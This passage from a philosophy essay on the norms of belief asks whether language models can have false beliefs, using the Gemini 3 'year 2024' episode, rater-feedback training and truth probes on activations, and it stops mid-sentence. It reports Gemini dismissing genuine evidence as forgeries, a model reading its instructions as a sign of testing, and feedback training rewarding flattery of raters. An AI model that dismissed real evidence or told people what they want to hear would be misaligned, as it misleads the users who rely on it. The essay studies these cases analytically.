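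He admits that the rule has another drawback. Something you can easily know might logically imply something too complicated for you to grasp. If being in a position to know the first put you in a position to know the second, you would again have an obligation you couldn't fulfil. So Swindlehurst suggests denying that people are always in a position to know what follows from what they are in a position to know.

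An example from Sven Rosenkranz supports this. You are alone in front of a bougainvillea with exactly seven blossoms, a storm is about to hit, and you know you will never be interested enough to count them. You are in a position to know that there are seven blossoms, because you could look. You are also in a position to know that nobody will ever know this. But you can't know both at once, since knowing that there are seven would make it false that nobody ever knows. Standard logics of knowledge don't allow this combination, so a defender of the rule needs a less familiar logic, which Swindlehurst doesn't develop.

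For Petra, the result is the same as before. She wouldn't know the time by believing that clock, so she ought not to believe it. But she can't tell this by looking at the clock, so it is tempting to say she did nothing wrong.

### A plastic plant among the real ones

The temptation is just as great with some false beliefs. Suppose Bea sees a potted plant in a garden centre's aisle for real plants and believes it's real. Every other plant in the aisle is real, but this one is plastic. Many philosophers would call her false belief justified because she formed it about as well as anyone could expect. A stronger example is someone whose brain is in a vat, where a computer feeds it all its experiences. She believes she has hands, and she could never have found out that she doesn't.

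If a belief has to comply with the knowledge norm to be justified, these beliefs aren't justified, and neither is Petra's. Sutton accepts this consequence. Bird and Huemer accept the norm but deny that a justified belief has to be knowledge. Williamson has more recently argued that people who think false beliefs can be justified confuse justifications with excuses. He distinguishes three norms, which look like this if the basic standard is knowledge:

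1. You ought to believe something only if you know it.
2. You ought to be disposed to comply with norm 1.
3. You ought to believe what someone with that disposition would believe in your situation.

The second and third norms derive from the first, much as a duty to keep promises makes it good to be the kind of person who keeps them. Such a person may still miss an appointment because her train breaks down. Similarly, Bea may be good at believing only what she knows, and another careful shopper would have believed the same thing about the plant. So she complies with the second and third norms but not the first. In Williamson's view, this gives her a good excuse but doesn't justify her belief.

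Williamson argues that complying with the third norm isn't enough for justification. His example is Connie, who is normally disposed to avoid contradictions. A device scrambles her working memory, and she comes to believe that 179 both is and isn't a prime number. Connie has the right disposition, so she believes what someone with that disposition would believe in her situation. She therefore complies with the third norm, but her belief doesn't seem justified.

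Defenders of justified false belief can reply that the third norm is the wrong one. They can propose instead that the belief must manifest a disposition to know. A fragile glass dropped in thick packaging is still fragile, but it doesn't break, so it doesn't manifest its fragility. Similarly, Connie still had a disposition to avoid contradictions, but the device kept her from manifesting it when she formed her belief about 179. Bea's belief did manifest a disposition to know, because she formed it by relying on her eyes and on the sign above the aisle. That method normally gives people knowledge about plants, though this time it gave her a false belief.

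This reply removes Connie as a counterexample, but it doesn't establish that Bea's belief is justified. Williamson could agree that Bea manifested a good disposition and say that this is what makes her excuse a good one. Bea's later behaviour gives some support to the view that her belief is justified. When she touches the plant, she'll give up her belief that it's real, but she'll have no reason to stop trusting signs in garden centres. People with excuses, by contrast, often do have something to change. The person who keeps promises should catch an earlier train if the one to her appointments keeps breaking down.

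Both sides agree that Bea's belief is incorrect, because the plant is plastic. They also agree that she would have neither a justification nor an excuse if she had noticed a "Made of polyester" label and ignored it.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, tried Google's language model Gemini 3 in November 2025, the day before its release. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (2025) quotes his account that the model "refused to believe me that it is 2025". The model kept giving the year as 2024.

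According to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025), Karpathy told the model the date and then showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google search results. It called these fakes and listed supposed signs that an AI had made them. Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to turn on the model's Google Search tool. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the headlines, accepted the date and apologised.

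A language model has no clock, so it has to get the date from the conversation or from a tool. The press reports say that Gemini 3's training data ended in 2024, while Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives January 2025 as the model's knowledge cutoff and tells developers to use search for anything later. Either way, the data contained very little from the year Karpathy was using the model.

Suppose Gemini had beliefs and believed the year was 2024. One wrong sentence wouldn't be enough to show this. In Futurism's *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027* (2026), the chatbot Claude denied that 2027 was next year, gave the date as 15 January 2026 in the same reply, and then corrected itself, which looks like a slip. Gemini, by contrast, kept to its answer and defended it against objections, which is more like what someone with a belief would do.

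Its belief was then false, so it was incorrect and broke the truth norm. It also broke the knowledge norm, because nobody can know a falsehood. The missing search tool doesn't change either judgment.

It is harder to say whether its training data supported the belief. Text from 2024 is full of sentences that treat 2024 as the present, so in one way the data pointed to that year just as Petra's clock pointed to ten past three. But Petra had no reason to think that her clock had stopped, whereas Gemini's data presumably included many descriptions of how language models are made and used. Developers collect the text, then train and test the model before releasing it, and people go on using it for months or longer. Given those delays, the data supported the claim that it was at least early 2025 and probably later.

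So the missing tool excuses Gemini for not knowing the year, but not for being sure it was 2024. Someone disposed to believe only what she knows would have left the question open, so Gemini also violated Williamson's third norm. If its training had left it unable to account for the delay, it would be more like Connie, who has an excuse but no justification.

The proposal about manifesting a disposition leads to a similar conclusion. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, users describe the same error in an earlier model. One user reports that the ordinary web version gave the right date while the version in Google's AI Studio kept giving the previous year. Another explains that the web version has tools for finding the date. A system with such tools may well be disposed to know what year it is. But with the tools off, that disposition can't produce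 its answer, any more than the wrapped glass can break.

An out-of-date chatbot can also be right by luck. Suppose its data name the director of a company, who was dismissed a month after the data end and got her job back last week. If the chatbot believes she is the director because of its old data, its belief is true but could easily have been false, and it isn't knowledge. This is Petra's situation, and Littlejohn and Williamson would disagree about it in the same way. Most of what the chatbot learned from the same data isn't right by luck, because it concerns facts that rarely or never change, such as the capital of Australia or the date of the Battle of Agincourt.

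### Seeing the evidence and still refusing

When Karpathy showed Gemini the articles, its excuse became much weaker. How much weaker depends on how likely it was that someone would fake them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts with a credence of 0.9 that it's 2024 and 0.1 that it's later. Suppose a user who disputes the date has a 0.5 chance of showing such articles if it really is later, but only a 0.01 chance of forging them if it's 2024. After seeing the articles, its credence that it's 2024 should be

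(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.009/0.059 ≈ 0.15.

So even a model that began far too confident that the year was 2024 should now put most of its probability on a later year. To keep 2024 at 0.9, it would have to rate users in 2024 as just as likely to forge such articles as users in 2025 would be to show it real ones.

The model had some reason to be suspicious. People do try to trick chatbots, and everything it had seen came from one person. Someone who has forged one screenshot can easily forge ten, so the later ones should have counted for less than the first. Search results don't depend on the user's honesty in the same way, so it was reasonable for them to have more effect than another screenshot. But this is only a reason to be unsure about the year, and doesn't support the claim that Karpathy was lying.

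The supposed signs of forgery are a worse error. Karpathy's evidence for the date was genuine, so Gemini was now wrong about the articles as well as the year, and its training data didn't support the new mistake. It seems to have assumed the year was 2024 and looked for faults in whatever conflicted with that. Someone can protect almost any belief this way. A user in the forum thread showed Gemini 2.5 a picture from his security camera. After it disputed the year, he persuaded it that he was sending information from the future. It then accepted his evidence but still held that the year was 2024.

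Bea would be in the same position if she touched the plant, felt plastic, and decided that the garden centre had coated a real plant to fool her. Her original belief might have been justified, or at least excusable, but she would no longer be manifesting any disposition that normally leads to knowledge. A defender of the truth norm who also accepts a norm of evidence can say the same. The belief was incorrect from the start, and keeping it despite the new evidence would also be unreasonable.

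Even if the model's belief was unreasonable, it might make more sense to blame a person for relying on its answer than to blame the model for giving it. Karpathy had forgotten to turn on the tool, and Google had told developers to use it for recent information.

Even with search, a chatbot may not accept current information as real. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) describes asking Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War. The model searched and gave a reasonable answer, but the visible record of its reasoning described the search results as looking like an "alternate reality or satire". In its reasoning about another question, it cited the date in its instructions, 12 February 2026, as a sign that someone was testing it. The paper says that the model nearly always reaches a reasonable answer eventually, after spending a lot of effort treating the present as a hypothetical.

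If those passages are a good guide to what the model took for granted, it was supposing that the year was 2026, much as Renzo supposed that his train wouldn't stop at Canal Street. It could then give correct answers about 2026 and still have a false belief about the year. Someone who saw only the answers would think it had accepted the date.

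## A language model before and after fine-tuning: do its states answer to truth?

Gemini was mistaken about the year only if it had a belief about the year. Hofweber and colleagues argue that some language models have no beliefs, however much they seem to know. In their view, pre-training doesn't make truth the standard for any of a model's internal states, so it doesn't give the model beliefs, but fine-tuning might.

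Many people mistakenly think that bats can't see. Suppose a developer pre-trains a model on text that often repeats this mistake, so the model gives "see" the highest probability as the next word after "Bats can't". The developer then fine-tunes the model using people's rankings of its answers, and afterwards it tells users that bats can see. Hofweber and colleagues would say that before fine-tuning the model produced a falsehood but wasn't mistaken about bats, and that afterwards it may have a correct belief about them.

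### Why predicting text may not be enough

Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Truth is the standard of correctness for beliefs, so a state without this standard isn't a belief.
2. The internal states of a pre-trained model are correct to the extent that they help it to learn and predict its training text.
3. A state can help with that without being true.
4. So truth isn't the standard for these states, and they aren't beliefs.

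Step 1 uses the same principle that separated Leo's belief that he was the head chef from his daydream. According to the rest of the argument, the model's states are like the daydream. If many of the texts say that bats can't see, a state that represents bats as blind may be exactly what is required to predict those texts.

Hofweber and colleagues grant that a model's internal states can represent the world, and their argument would apply even if those representations were accurate. Suppose every sentence about animals in the training text happened to be true. The model might then represent bats very accurately, but only because doing so helped it predict that text. If the text had been full of errors, representing bats with the same errors would have helped just as much.

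It may be natural to say that a model knows a lot about bats, but Hofweber and colleagues argue that it doesn't follow that the model has beliefs about them. Most philosophers think that nobody can know something without believing it. Yet a dictionary contains a lot of knowledge about words, and you can learn from tracks in the snow that an animal has gone by, though neither the dictionary nor the snow believes anything.

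These examples show only that apparent knowledge isn't enough to establish belief. A model could still be very different from a dictionary, which does nothing with its definition of "bat," because a model's internal states affect what it writes in all sorts of conversations.

If Hofweber and colleagues are right, it also makes no sense to call a pre-trained model irrational for contradicting itself. Its training text contains both the claim that bats can't see and the claim that they see well at dusk, and a model that has learned this text properly should reproduce both. People learn from the world, which contains no contradictions, so someone who believes both claims has made a mistake.

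### Accuracy as a means to prediction

The claim about pre-trained states in step 2 is the most doubtful. It assumes that the goal of training is also the standard for judging each state it produces. Natural selection favours animals that reproduce, but the function of a heart is to pump blood, and on Papineau's account the function of a belief is to carry accurate information. Likewise, training might favour an internal state because it matches the facts about bats, if that helps the model predict text.

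In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein answer the claim that models only predict words by pointing out that some grasp of physics, for example, helps in predicting the words of a physics textbook. They compare training with natural selection, since training keeps the weights that reduce prediction errors much as selection keeps the traits that help animals survive. Mutations are random, while a training algorithm changes the weights in the direction that reduces the error. They don't think this difference matters, because both processes make it clear what it means to work normally or abnormally. Herrmann and Levinstein also point out, in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), that a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal.

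The best support for this reply comes from a study of the board game Othello. Researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves and found that it kept an internal record of which squares were black, white or empty. When they altered the record, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. If the record is wrong about a square, the model will tend to predict illegal moves. So the record helps with prediction by matching the board, and it seems fair to call it incorrect when it doesn't match.

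In Othello, though, the list of moves completely determines the board, so an accurate record of the board can't conflict with what the model needs to predict. Text about bats can conflict with the facts, since many writers say, falsely, that bats can't see. If training kept a state because it led the model to predict that claim, it isn't clear whether the state's function was to match the facts about bats, in which case it failed, or to match what people write about them, in which case it succeeded.

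Philosophers of biology have a similar problem with toads. A toad's eyes and brain respond to small, dark, moving objects, and toads that responded this way caught more flies. Karen Neander holds that the toad's perceptual state therefore represents something small, dark and moving. If a toad snaps at a small, dark cardboard pellet moving past it, the toad hasn't misperceived anything on her view, but it has made an error if the state represents food. The history of selection is the same on both readings, and philosophers disagree about which one it supports.

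Someone who thinks that pre-trained models have beliefs could reply that a model may represent bats separately from what most people think about them. A novelist who knows that bats can see can still write a character who thinks they can't. A model that has to predict the words of both zoologists and frightened campers might likewise do best with both representations, provided the one of bats is accurate. That representation would then have the function of matching bats, even without fine-tuning, and it would be incorrect if it showed them as blind. Whether a particular model is organised this way depends on its internal structure and can't be inferred from its training goal.

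This reply doesn't help with a falsehood that every training text repeats, because training would never favour the truth over it. But human beliefs about distant galaxies can be incorrect even though natural selection never acted on their accuracy. If the function belongs to a general capacity for representing the world, it covers such cases too. A model might also have this capacity, though it would be harder to demonstrate than an internal record of an Othello board.

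Papineau would add that a function like this doesn't create a norm with real authority. But Hofweber and colleagues don't need such a norm for step 1, which is only about what makes a belief correct as a belief.

### How truth could become the standard

Hofweber and colleagues describe several ways in which a model could come to have beliefs:

- Developers can fine-tune it for truthfulness, for instance with human feedback, so that it acquires the function of producing true text.
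- They can pre-train it on text that they have chosen because it is true.
- They can connect it to the world through perception, for instance with a camera, so that its internal states respond to what is in front of it.

Pictures alone wouldn't be enough for perception. A model trained on comic books as well as text would still have no proper connection to the world.

Hofweber and colleagues think the purpose of a model's training matters to whether it has beliefs, including whether its developers chose the text for its truth. Suppose two developers pre-train identical models on the same encyclopedia, one because it is accurate and the other because it is free. If every step of training is the same, the models end up with the same weights and give the same answers. Yet the view seems to imply, strangely, that only the first model might have beliefs.

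*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares base models with versions that have had further training, and finds that much the same pattern in the activations separates true statements from false ones in both. So a state that represents bats as blind could look similar before and after fine-tuning, but count as a belief only afterwards.

This isn't absurd, because standards can depend on how something came to have its role. There is nothing wrong with a 980-gram stone on a beach, but if a greengrocer uses the same stone as a one-kilogram weight, it is 20 grams too light. But people also use beliefs to explain what someone says and does, and the two encyclopedia models would behave identically. Anyone who thinks, as Ross and Schroeder do, that a belief is whatever plays a certain part in reasoning has no reason to treat them differently.

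Feedback applies to a model's answers rather than its internal states, so it most directly gives the model the function of producing true answers. Hofweber and colleagues assume that the model also has internal representations that are properly connected to the text it produces. If so, the standard for the answers can also apply to those representations.

Not every state that affects a model's answer has the function of being accurate about the answer's subject. Suppose a model has one state about what bats can do and another about what its user hopes to hear, and both affect what it says about bats. The state about bats may have the function of being accurate about bats, but the other helps by being accurate about the user, so it isn't wrong about bats even when it makes the model say something false. Before calling the model mistaken about bats, someone would have to find out which of its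 states led to the answer.

### Do human raters reward truth?

Hofweber and colleagues raise another problem themselves. Human feedback connects a model with what the raters believe, which isn't always true.

Suppose a model is trained on people's ratings of answers to 1,000 questions, and the raters always prefer the answer they believe. They are right about 950 of the questions and wrong about 50. They will approve 950 answers from a model that always gives the true answer, and all 1,000 from a model that always gives the answer they believe. Training therefore favours the model that agrees with the raters. If the developer pays them to look things up and they are then wrong about only 5 questions, that model's advantage falls from 50 approvals to 5.

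Raters may also prefer an answer because it is flattering. Herrmann and Levinstein note that training on human feedback makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. In *Truth machines*, Munn, Magee and Arora (2023) study InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model trained this way. They trace what counts as truth in the model to a mixture of the data, the model's design and social feedback.

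Suppose the developer asked raters to reward true answers, but they rewarded the model for saying that bats can't see. The state behind this answer fulfils its function if that function is whatever training favoured the state for, but not if the function depends on what the developer wanted. People do judge instruments by what their makers wanted. If a factory prints a thermometer's scale five degrees too high, the readings are incorrect, even though the thermometer works exactly as the factory built it.

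Hofweber and colleagues often write about a model's purpose, which suggests that they would judge it like the thermometer. But a publisher wants an encyclopedia to be true, and the encyclopedia still has no beliefs. The developer's wishes can make the answer about bats incorrect as an answer, but whatever produced that answer isn't a belief unless it already represents bats and is connected in the right way to what the model says.

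The demand for a direct connection with truth may be too strict. Hofweber and colleagues observe that a camera connects a model only with how things appear, and that philosophers have long had the same worry about human perception. Nobody concludes that people have no beliefs about the world. However, the world also corrects people in ways that don't depend on appearances. Someone who eats a poisonous mushroom will fall ill even if it looked edible. A model gets no such correction when a rater mistakes a false answer for a true one, because it is still rewarded.

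In some kinds of training, a model's reward depends on whether its output works. If a developer trains a model to write programs and runs each one, a program that crashes gets no reward, however convincing it looks to a reader. This makes a stronger case that truth is the standard for the model's states about programming than for its states about bats. A single model might therefore have beliefs on some subjects and not on others.

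Fine-tuning doesn't remove the effects of pre-training. Suppose the model tells one user that bats can see and another that they can't. If truth is now its standard, it has failed to be consistent. But it has also learned its inconsistent training text rather well. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a contradiction doesn't show whether the model is irrational, because two conflicting standards apply to it at once.

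To separate them, researchers would need a model whose pre-training text was consistent, or inconsistent to a known degree. Nobody can check all internet text for consistency, because testing even simple logical formulas can take impractically long. Hofweber and colleagues have therefore begun to train new models on partly artificial text.

### Could a model be unfit for any norm?

Hernandez Flowerman is more pessimistic. She argues that language models can't have beliefs on some widely accepted views of what belief is, and she divides the possible views into these groups:

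- There are no norms of belief in any sense.
- There may be a norm of belief, but only a trivial or purely conceptual one. She calls this mere constitutivism.
- There is a norm of belief in a stronger sense. This is normativism.

She holds that if either mere constitutivism or normativism is correct, the structure of language models prevents them from having beliefs or intentions. Papineau could avoid this conclusion, since he denies that belief has any special norms.

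Like Hofweber and colleagues, she argues from a link between belief and norms, but they think the right training can provide what a pre-trained model lacks. Fine-tuning changes a network's weights but normally not its design, so if the design is the obstacle, it is hard to see how training on people's ratings would remove it.

How plausible this is depends on what something must be like for a norm to apply to it. Normativists such as Shah connect the norm with deliberation, as when Leo asks himself whether to believe that he is the head chef. A language model might plausibly be unable to do that. But a dog that barks at the wrong tree doesn't deliberate like Leo either, and many people would say that it has a false belief about where the cat is.

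Her conclusion about mere constitutivism is more surprising. If the norm is only that a belief is correct when it is true, a believer seems to need very little to satisfy it. A model might satisfy it by having an internal state whose function is to match the facts. To rule this out, she would need to show that a model can't have such a state, and the Othello record looks like one.

As Goldstein and Levinstein present it, the philosopher Grace Helton's argument is that you have a belief only if you are obliged to change it when you get strong evidence against it. You are obliged to do something only if you can do it, so you must be able to change your beliefs. A language model's weights stay fixed after training. If that means it can't change its mind, then on this argument it has no beliefs.

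Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do learn within a conversation. If a user gives a model good evidence that bats can see, the model can rely on this in later answers, although its weights stay the same. They suggest that the model might have temporary beliefs in its activations, even if what it stores in its weights never changes and so doesn't count as belief. They also note that people forget many of their beliefs, so a model's losing its beliefs when the conversation ends doesn't mean it never had any.

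Hofweber and colleagues don't think it makes sense yet to ask whether a model revises its beliefs rationally, because it is unclear what would count as the model's evidence. When a developer edits the weights to correct an error about bats, the change comes from outside the model and isn't its response to reasons. But they think a model with truth as its standard ought to be consistent after the change, whatever caused it.

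Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang argue in *Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think* that thinkers are by nature rational, and that ChatGPT, if it thinks, doesn't respond correctly to its evidence. They conclude that it doesn't think. The strength of this argument depends largely on how much rationality they require. A person who ignores evidence that bats can see is still a thinker. If thinkers only have to be subject to a norm of rationality, ChatGPT's bad responses could violate that norm without showing that it doesn't think.

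Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reject the argument and suggest that if models think, their thinking is probably purely associative. The word "bat" might bring "blind" to mind, as "salt" brings "pepper". An association like this isn't true or false, and a person who makes it may know that bats can see. If a model has only such associations, nothing inside it is false, and it isn't mistaken about bats.

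### Answers without meaning

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if there are suitable intentions behind them, and that language models don't have these intentions. If they are right, the sentence "Bats can't see", which has so far counted as false, is neither true nor false when a chatbot produces it.

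In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally take her to mean a cricket bat, which would make her statement true. Yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what she said was false, because she was talking about an animal. So her intention helps to determine what she said, even when the situation suggests something else.

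"Bats can't see" is false if "bats" means the animals and true if it means cricket bats. When a person says it, her intention determines which she means. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, a chatbot has no such intention, so there is no fact about which claim it made.

They think the problem is general, even though most sentences aren't ambiguous in this way. Sounds and marks get their meaning from conventions, which could have been different, and a speaker's intention determines which conventions are in force. If Sita says "There is something in the boot", she may mean footwear or the back of a car, depending on whether she is speaking Canadian or British English. They argue that without any intention, her words wouldn't belong to one language rather than another. She still can't mean whatever she likes, because her listeners must have some chance of understanding her.

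A common reply is that a chatbot can borrow meanings from the people who wrote its training text. You can use the name "Aristotle" without having met him because you defer to others who use it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can borrow meanings. If Sita overhears someone say that a bat is stuck in the window and repeats it without knowing which kind of bat, her report means whatever the original speaker meant. But in her case, a particular speaker's intention decides the meaning. A chatbot's training text contains millions of uses of "bat" by different people, so something would have to connect the chatbot's sentence with some of those uses and not others.

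The user may provide this connection. Hattiangadi and Schoubye set aside cases where a model takes over the meaning from the user's prompt when they discuss the word "tall", which means one thing for a five-year-old and another for an adult. Suppose a user asks "Can bats see?", meaning the animals, and the chatbot replies "No". The reply plausibly takes its content from the question and is therefore false. If so, many of a chatbot's answers could be wrong even if it has no intentions. This is harder to apply to a long essay on bats, where most of the sentences don't repeat anything the user said.

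One could also argue that a model does have the necessary intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny this because of how models process information and because models learn only from text, but many current models also take in images. Whether a chatbot means anything therefore depends partly on whether it has a mind. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts positions partly by whether they attribute meaning to language models, to chatbots trained with feedback, or to both. So fine-tuning could matter to meaning as well as to belief.

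Even if a model's outputs are meaningless, its internal states might still represent something. Goldstein and Levinstein compare such a model to a person who knows no French but can read French sentences aloud from a phonetic script. It is debatable whether her sounds mean anything, but she has plenty of beliefs. Likewise, a model could represent bats incorrectly and produce words that don't express that representation.

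Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can learn from a chatbot even though its words mean nothing. A reader interprets the words as English and may learn something from them, as a hunter learns from tracks. If she reads "Bats can't see" and believes it, she is mistaken about bats, and the chatbot has misled her without saying anything false.

### Accounts that don't start from norms

Many philosophers decide whether something has beliefs without asking what standard applies to its states. Their views often allow that a model could believe something false, but they don't all imply that such a belief would be incorrect.

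If Goldstein and Levinstein are right that models represent the world, a state that represents bats as blind is false. If training gave that state the function of matching the facts about bats, it is also incorrect in the way a faulty instrument's reading is. It might still not be a belief, because on most theories beliefs must also combine with desires to produce action.

Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. Its desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for the actions to promote them. Suppose a church asks an AI agent to light its tower without disturbing the bats in the roof, and the agent orders floodlights. This plan would make sense if bats couldn't see, so the agent may believe that they can't. Because that belief is false, the plan will fail and the lights will disturb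 the bats. Interpretationism can explain this failure, but it doesn't imply that the agent ought to have believed something else.

Goldstein and Levinstein list several reasons for doubt about such agents. The church supplied the goal, the agent may remember nothing about the job in its next session, and a small change in the wording of the request might lead to a quite different plan. They think this instability may be the most serious problem. One response is that each conversation creates a new agent with its own beliefs. If one agent thinks bats are blind and another thinks they can see, that is no more an inconsistency than a disagreement between two strangers. Another response is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. They leave the question of belief open.

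Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, is cautious about using the word "belief" for a bare language model. In his view, the word ordinarily applies to agents that interact with the world and can check their beliefs against it. Given the beginning of a sentence about the first person to walk on the Moon, a bare model predicts which words are likely to come next in human writing. It does the same with a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed, and "the Shire" is a good continuation although no such place exists. By this standard, "see" may be a good continuation of "Bats can't", and a model that produces it hasn't made a mistake about bats even though the sentence is false.

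Shanahan thinks it is more appropriate to talk of belief when a model is part of a larger system with tools, cameras or a robot's body. It is more natural to call a robot mistaken if it can watch bats steer towards a lit window and still treats them as blind. Hofweber and colleagues similarly suggest that a camera could give a model beliefs, but they think the camera matters because it gives the internal states the function of being true. Shanahan's point is about when the ordinary word "belief" applies.

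Eric Schwitzgebel holds that someone believes something if they fit the stereotype of a believer closely enough. The stereotype for believing that bats can't see includes saying so, inferring that light won't bother them, and feeling surprised when one reacts to a torch. A chatbot might say the right things and draw some of the right inferences, but it may feel nothing. Schwitzgebel allows for cases in between, where it is not quite right to either say or deny that someone has a belief.

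If the chatbot fits the stereotype well enough, it believes that bats can't see, and by the usual principle its belief is incorrect. But the stereotype only describes dispositions, so that principle has to be added to it. In-between cases are more awkward, because if it is only partly right to say that the chatbot believes this, it is presumably only partly right to say that it is mistaken, even though the proposition is completely false.

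The philosopher David Chalmers uses the term "quasi-belief" to avoid settling whether a model really believes anything. Roughly, a system has a quasi-belief if someone can interpret its behaviour as though it had that belief. The agent that ordered floodlights has a quasi-belief that bats can't see, provided the rest of its behaviour fits. The quasi-belief is false because its content is false. It is also incorrect if the standard of correctness for beliefs extends to quasi-beliefs, but the definition doesn't imply that it does.

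In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), Peter Hase and colleagues quote Daniel Dennett's remark that you might as well call a raccoon's internal state a belief, because if you call it a "registration" instead, you'll still use the same logic to predict what the raccoon does. They also point out that some strict definitions of belief would rule out many beliefs that people actually have.

Dennett's point works well for prediction. If you know the agent's goal and that it treats bats as blind, you can predict the floodlights without deciding whether it has a belief or a quasi-belief. But the prediction would be just as good if truth weren't a standard for any of the agent's states, so its success can't show that the agent was mistaken about bats.

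## Reading beliefs from a model's activations

The Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon, though people often say it is. If a language model generates this false claim in reply to a user, it may represent the claim as true, or it may represent it as false and repeat it because so many people do. In the second case, the output is false but the model isn't mistaken about the wall. The output is the same in both cases, so researchers have tried to distinguish them by training probes on the model's activations.

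### Training a truth probe

In a simplified example, a model's activations at one layer consist of two numbers, *a* and *b*. (Real models have thousands.) Researchers run four statements through the model and record both numbers at the last word of each. They use the last word because information in these models only flows forward, so the activations at an earlier word can't reflect what comes after it.

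| Statement | Label | *a* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | 4 | 1 |
| Whales are mammals | True | 3 | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan | False | 1 | 2 |
| Whales are fish | False | 0 | 4 |

The probe receives the numbers and the labels but not the sentences. An algorithm adjusts it until its scores are close to 1 for the statements labelled true and close to 0 for the others. Here *b* seems to depend on the topic, since it is low for Paris and high for whales, so the probe might learn to ignore it and use only *a*:

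score = 1 / (1 + e⁴⁻²ᵃ)

This gives the four statements scores of 0.98, 0.88, 0.12 and 0.02. The researchers then run "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" through the model. If *a* is 3, the probe's score is 0.88.

The score means that, in the respect the probe measures, the model's activations for this statement resemble those for the statements labelled true, not that the statement has an 88 per cent chance of being true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, also warn against treating such a score as the model's credence. Training penalises the probe, not the model, for inaccurate scores, so the probe will convert the activations into whatever numbers minimise that penalty.

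### Is the probe wrong, or the model?

The probe has marked the false statement about the Great Wall as true. Perhaps the model represents the statement as true, and the probe has correctly detected the model's mistake. Or perhaps the model represents it as false, and the probe is wrong because *a* measures something else, such as how often people make a claim.

The researchers can't settle this by checking the facts about the wall, because those facts are the same under both explanations. If they treat every falsehood the probe marks "true" as the probe's error, and retrain it until no such errors remain, they'll never find a false belief. Similarly, a teacher who always read a pupil's terrible handwriting in whichever way made his answer correct would give him full marks whatever he believed.

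A very accurate probe can also misreport what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to forecasting share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. Your forecasts are accurate and based entirely on his advice, but they aren't what he believes, and he uses his own predictions when he buys shares. A probe could likewise extract the truth from a model whose own view was false.

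Before we can call a model's belief false, we need to identify the belief without assuming it is true. This is usually easy with people. If a tourist takes binoculars on a trip to the Moon to look at the Great Wall, we can tell from what she says and does that she believes she will be able to see it from there, and then compare that belief with the facts.

### Probes that failed on "not"

In a paper published in a philosophy journal in 2025, Levinstein and Herrmann tested two ways of training probes. One, developed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, uses labels, as in the example above. Azaria and Mitchell had collected 6,084 statements on six subjects, including animals, cities and inventions, about half of them true. They trained probes on five subjects and tested them on the remaining one, to check that the probes hadn't just learned something specific to one subject.

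Levinstein and Herrmann repeated this on LLaMA 30b, a 60-layer model from Meta, and added a large set of statements about capitals. The probes again did fairly well on subjects they hadn't been trained on, with accuracies from 69 per cent for chemical elements to 97 per cent for capitals. The capitals result is less impressive because those statements overlap a lot with the ones about cities.

Azaria and Mitchell's data contained hardly any negated statements. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore took statements such as "The earth orbits the sun" and added versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would be right about half the time. They tested the probes on these, and then trained new probes that had also seen the plain versions of the test statements and 550 negated statements about companies. These are the results for scientific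 facts:

| Layer | Plain statements | Negated statements | Negated statements, after the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

Results were similar for negated statements about companies, with accuracies of 43 to 56 per cent before extra training and 57 to 63 per cent after it.

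The scores below 50 per cent suggest that the probes were partly responding to whether "earth" and "orbits the sun" go together, even when the statement contained "not". A probe that was right about 82 per cent of the plain statements and ignored "not" would be right about only 18 per cent of their negations. The real probes scored between that and chance. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had probably found a feature that correlates with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere.

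They expect that more varied training data, including more negations, would produce better probes, but they think a deeper problem would remain. A probe learns to predict labels, so researchers can train it only on statements they can label with confidence. For such statements, many other properties coincide with truth, such as being true and easy to check online, or being accepted by scientists. Including popular myths like the one about the Great Wall would rule out that the probe tracks what is commonly believed, but not that it tracks what scientists accept, since the people writing the labels rely on scientists too.

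Later researchers have dealt with negation much better. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger and colleagues report a classifier that separates simple true and false statements with 94 per cent accuracy. They found two directions in the activations. One separates true from false in the same way for all statements, while the other reverses when a statement contains a negation. A probe trained only on statements without negation can't distinguish the two, so it may use both, and the one that reverses will then push it towards wrong answers on negated statements. This would explain the scores below 50 per cent, but not what the model believes when the probe marks a falsehood as true.

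### Probes without labels

The other method that Levinstein and Herrmann tested seems better suited to finding false beliefs, because it doesn't use the truth at all. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed it in 2022 under the name Contrast-Consistent Search. Researchers give the probe pairs of statements, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat", without saying which is true. If the probe gives them scores of *p* and *q*, its penalty is

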